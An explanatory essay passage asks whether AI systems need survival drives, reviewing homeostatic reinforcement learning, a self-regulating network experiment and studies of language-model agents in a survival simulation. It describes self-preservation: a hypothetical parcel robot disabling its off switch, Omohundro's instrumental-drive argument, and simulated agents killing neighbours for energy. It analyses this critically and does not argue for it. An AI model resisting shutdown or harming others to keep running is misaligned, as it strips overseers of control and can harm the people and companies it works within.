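The proposed causes of miscounting letters have nothing to do with survival. One is that a model receives "strawberry" as a few tokens, not ten letters. *ECG-aBcDe* (2025) describes another, which is that attention weights add up to 1. If three r's carried identical information and each got a weight of one third, their weighted average would be the same as for a single r, and the count would be lost. Models count more accurately if they write out the steps first.

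Survival doesn't directly explain why people can count letters either, since writing, like mathematics, is a recent invention. For Karpathy's explanation to work, the threat of death must have produced a general ability that people now apply to letters. But desert ants also die when they fail to find their way home, and their navigation works only in certain surroundings. Selection rewards competence in the situations a species meets, much as training rewards competence at the tasks developers include. Since people and ants both face the threat of death, it can't explain why people are more general.

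Karpathy's other explanation fits the evidence better. In *Verifiability*, he argues that models improve fastest at tasks they can practise, where attempts are easy to repeat and a program can score them. Letter counting meets these conditions, yet models were bad at it for about two years. In a 2026 talk, he added that developers have to care enough about a task to train for it. He published the talk as *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, with text cleaned up by a language model. He thinks the models improved so much at chess between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI added a large amount of chess data.

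In the same talk, he said developers had patched the strawberry error and gave a newer example. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, a leading model may recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. So abilities remain uneven, as he predicted. But developers fixed the strawberry error without giving models anything to lose, and gaps in training explain the remaining errors at least as well as the absence of death does.

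### Jonas, Damasio and Seth on life and mind

A stronger view, developed by the philosopher Hans Jonas in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), holds that minds depend on life. A stone continues to exist without doing anything, but an organism dies unless it constantly replaces its own material by taking in food and getting rid of waste. Because it has to act to stay alive, things around it can be good or bad for it. Jonas thought that having a purpose of one's own begins here. A self-steering torpedo corrects its course towards a ship, but the purpose belongs to the people who fired it.

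Jonas's argument is about whose purpose an action serves, and it doesn't imply that the torpedo will miss its target. Someone can accept the argument and still expect machines without purposes of their own to outperform people at any task people set them.

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio regards feelings as the mental expression of homeostasis, the process that keeps internal conditions such as temperature within the range needed to survive. In 2019, he and Kingson Man proposed building robots with soft, vulnerable bodies that the robots would have to look after. They suggested that such a machine might have something like feelings, and that these might help it adapt when its surroundings change. Researchers can test whether it adapts better by comparing scores, but the scores would not settle whether it felt anything.

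Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, writes mainly about consciousness. He argues that brains evolved to predict and regulate the state of a living body, and that emotions and the sense of being a self come from this regulation. He concludes that consciousness may require life. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, so he doesn't expect a model to become conscious merely by becoming more capable.

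The usual objection is that if regulation is what matters, a machine that regulates itself the same way should do just as well, whatever it is made of. Seth replies that in living things the regulation extends to the chemistry that keeps each cell alive, so we may not be able to separate what a brain does from what it is made of. What Hinton's mortal computers have learned can't be separated from their hardware either, though they need not be alive. Nobody has a test that would decide this, and a benchmark score would be compatible with either answer.

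### Reward as the reduction of a need

Standard reinforcement learning leaves open where rewards come from, and in practice a developer chooses them. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive them from an animal's needs. Each internal condition $h_i$, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point $h_i^*$. Drive measures how far the animal is from its set points, and the reward for an outcome is how much it reduces the drive:

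$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n}, \qquad r = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

$H_t$ is the animal's internal state at time $t$, $K_t$ is the change the outcome makes to it, and $m$ and $n$ control how steeply drive grows. With a single condition and $m = n = 1$, drive is the distance from the set point.

The value of food depends on the state of the animal that eats it. Suppose an animal's energy should be 100 and is now 70, so its drive is 30. A meal that adds 20 reduces its drive to 10, for a reward of 20. If its energy were 95, the same meal would take it to 115 and raise its drive from 5 to 15, for a reward of −10.

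Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and the formula captures this if $n$ is greater than $m$ and both exceed 1. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, drive is the square of the distance, so the meal is worth 900 − 100 = 800 at an energy of 70, but only 625 − 25 = 600 at 75. If drive were just the distance, the meal would be worth 20 to any animal whose energy is 80 or less.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its total reward also keeps its internal state as close as possible to the set points over time, provided it values later rewards less than earlier ones. Without this discounting, a dangerous detour can leave the total reward unchanged. One animal's drive falls from 10 straight to 0 and stays there, giving a reward of 10. Another's rises from 10 to 50 and then falls to 0, giving rewards of −40 and 50, which also add up to 10. If a reward one step later counts for only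 90 percent as much, the detour gives −40 + 45 = 5, which is less than the 10 from the direct route.

The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises. In one experiment, animals received the same signal each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also learned to warm itself in response to the signal, because doing so kept its temperature closer to its set point.

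A developer could give any program this kind of reward, and it would learn to keep a number called "energy" close to 100. But the program would run just as well with the number at 20. Low energy is a threat to an animal because the body that learns needs that energy to survive.

### A network that can alter its own learning

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tried to build that connection into a small neural network. The network had to recognise handwritten digits while regulating its own learning rate, which sets how much its parameters change after each example. If the rate is too low, the network adapts slowly, and if it is too high, each new example can undo earlier learning.

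The digits 0 to 4 lowered the network's learning rate, and the digits 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could accept or reject the current digit's effect. It first trained two simulated versions of itself on its recent images, one at the current rate and one at the altered rate. It accepted the change if the version trained at the altered rate classified those images more accurately.

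Meanwhile, the researchers kept changing the task by swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits. After a swap of 0 and 9, every picture of a 0 was labeled "nine" and had the opposite effect on the learning rate. At the highest swap rate, they made 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or one every 100 images. Only about 20 of those images would show the swapped digits, so the network had very little time to relearn them.

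The comparison networks had the same design, but one kept its learning rate constant and the other changed it at random. With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate and the self-regulating network was slightly behind. These two stayed close up to about 10 swaps per pass. At 500 swaps, the constant-rate network fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. The random-rate network's results varied widely. Experiments with pictures of clothing instead of digits gave similar results.

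The self-regulating network did well because it raised its learning rate when labels changed often. It was slow to lower the rate when the changes stopped, which may explain why it sometimes did relatively badly in stable periods.

It is doubtful that vulnerability caused the gain. The researchers write that misreading a digit can harm the network because it will then mispredict the digit's effect. But in their published algorithm, the effect depends on the label the network predicts, not the true one. If the network misclassifies a 2 as a 7, it tests a higher learning rate, and if it accepts the change, it gets that higher rate. The predicted label only sets whether the network tests a higher or lower rate, and the simulation's result determines whether it keeps the change.

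A network with no needs might do just as well if it tossed a coin to choose the direction and then ran the same simulation. The researchers didn't include this comparison, and they acknowledge that they didn't test standard methods that adjust the size of each update during training. The experiment shows that an adjustable learning rate helps when a task keeps changing, but not that a network has to be at risk to benefit. Because the network's size stayed fixed, the experiment also can't show whether scale would bring the same benefit.

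### Self-preservation as a means to other goals

In Jonas's account, an organism's purposes come from its need to stay alive. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro reversed this order in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", arguing that a system could have a reason to stay in operation simply because it has some other goal. His example is a robot built only to play chess. It can't win games while switched off, so a sufficiently capable one will resist being switched off unless its designers take precautions.

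Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible. It has 100 left and just enough time to deliver them, but someone is about to switch it off. If it does nothing, it will deliver none of them. Disabling the switch would take as long as one delivery and leave time for the other 99, so the robot disables it. It needs no fear of death to do this, and it would place no value on surviving once the parcels had run out.

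Bostrom extended the argument in *Superintelligence*. People usually value their own survival for its own sake, but an artificial system need not. He argued that systems with very different final goals would still tend to seek some of the same means to those goals, including self-preservation and resources.

The argument holds only if the system has a goal that extends into the future, understands that being switched off would get in the way, and can do something about it. If another robot would deliver the parcels equally well, switching off the first one doesn't interfere with its goal. The same is true if its goal includes stopping when told to. Within these limits, the argument is convincing, and it applies even to a system that is no more like a living thing than a chess program is.

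This makes self-preserving behaviour poor evidence of a survival drive like an animal's. An animal that flees and a robot that protects its switch may behave alike, but they would act differently after the robot's goal was complete.

### Language-model agents that need energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language model agents in a simulated world, a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Moving used 2 units of energy and staying still used 1, while reaching an energy source gave 50. An agent that ran out of energy died and disappeared. Agents could also send messages, share energy, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. They received these rules but no instruction to survive.

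For a test of extreme scarcity, the researchers placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources. In the treasure test, they told an agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. Sometimes the way was safe, and sometimes it led through a poison zone, with a warning that any agent stepping into it would soon die. The table gives the share of trials in which agents attacked or followed the instruction:

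| Model | Attacked under scarcity | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the instruction, safe route | Followed the instruction, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
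| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of the scarcity trials. One agent that attacked first sent its neighbour an apology, explaining that it needed energy to survive.

The numbers are probably based on very few trials. Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many they ran, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which would fit six trials per condition. GPT-4o would then have attacked in five of six trials, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the attack rate of about 36 percent to nearly 100. Its attacks would have fallen from five to one when the researchers told it that it was playing a game, but a gap at least this large would turn up about 8 percent of the time even if the wording made no difference.

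Masumori and Ikegami's results don't clearly support their conclusion that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4o attacked and its smaller version did not, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the more capable Pro. In the poison test, the models the researchers describe as larger were the most likely to walk into danger, whereas a survival drive that grew with size should have made them less likely to. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of scale, because the companies don't publish the sizes of these models.

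Avoiding the poison might not come from a wish to survive for its own sake either, because an agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure. On the researchers' measure of progress north, obedient agents typically reached 6.7 in the poison condition, compared with about 14 on the safe route, so the poison probably stopped them early. Turning back may have been a sensible response to a task that looked impossible, as Omohundro's argument would predict.

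In the scarcity test there was no task to protect, so imitation of human text, which Masumori and Ikegami themselves favour, is a better explanation. Human writing is full of reasoning about hunger, danger and competition, and a model that learns to continue it also learns what characters in those situations tend to do. The instructions mentioned energy, death and killing, and included a request for each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings". A model could produce an attack from these cues just as it could write the next scene of a survival story.

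Masumori and Ikegami also suggest that GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the game version points to a genuine survival instinct in the original one. Imitation explains the drop at least as well, because the agent's energy and risk of death were the same in both versions and only the description changed. The researchers did check that "attack" and "attack and eliminate" gave results similar to "attack and kill", but with all three wordings the prompt still described a world in which agents die. A more informative test would keep the rules and replace the vocabulary, so that an agent whose "score" reached zero left the grid.

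Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because all these models learned from large amounts of human writing and still behaved differently from one another. Their developers' later training may account for some of the differences, such as Haiku's generosity. An imitated motive can also have real effects. A model with access to a company's computers could harm the company by copying a character fighting for its life, whether or not the model had anything to fear.

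### Ability, motives and scale

There is little evidence that lacking survival drives limits an AI's ability. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people did, even though its parameters were fixed and it had no needs to satisfy. The best evidence that survival drives do matter is Man and colleagues' experiment, but an adjustable learning rate may explain its result. None of these experiments tested whether a need to survive would help a system that must act for years without instructions. It might, because hunger gives an animal something to do when nobody has set it a task.

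The difference in motives is better supported, but it is more in where motives come from than in how a system behaves. An animal tries to stay alive because it descends from a long line of ancestors that survived. A model may act similarly because it imitates people or because staying in operation helps it complete a task. It may also obey an instruction that leads to its simulated death, as GPT-4.1 did in the poison test.

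Scaling could affect this behaviour because a larger model can imitate human motives more accurately, and one that plans better is more likely to notice that being switched off would interfere with its goal. Masumori and Ikegami's results are too mixed to show whether either effect is stronger. Developers can also train models to accept being stopped.

More parameters, data or computing power would not give a model a stake in its own existence in Jonas's sense. Companies withdraw models that users dislike, and this kind of selection, which Karpathy calls commercial evolution, favours models that please people. But a model can be selected this way without having to do anything to stay in existence, whereas an animal has to keep finding food.
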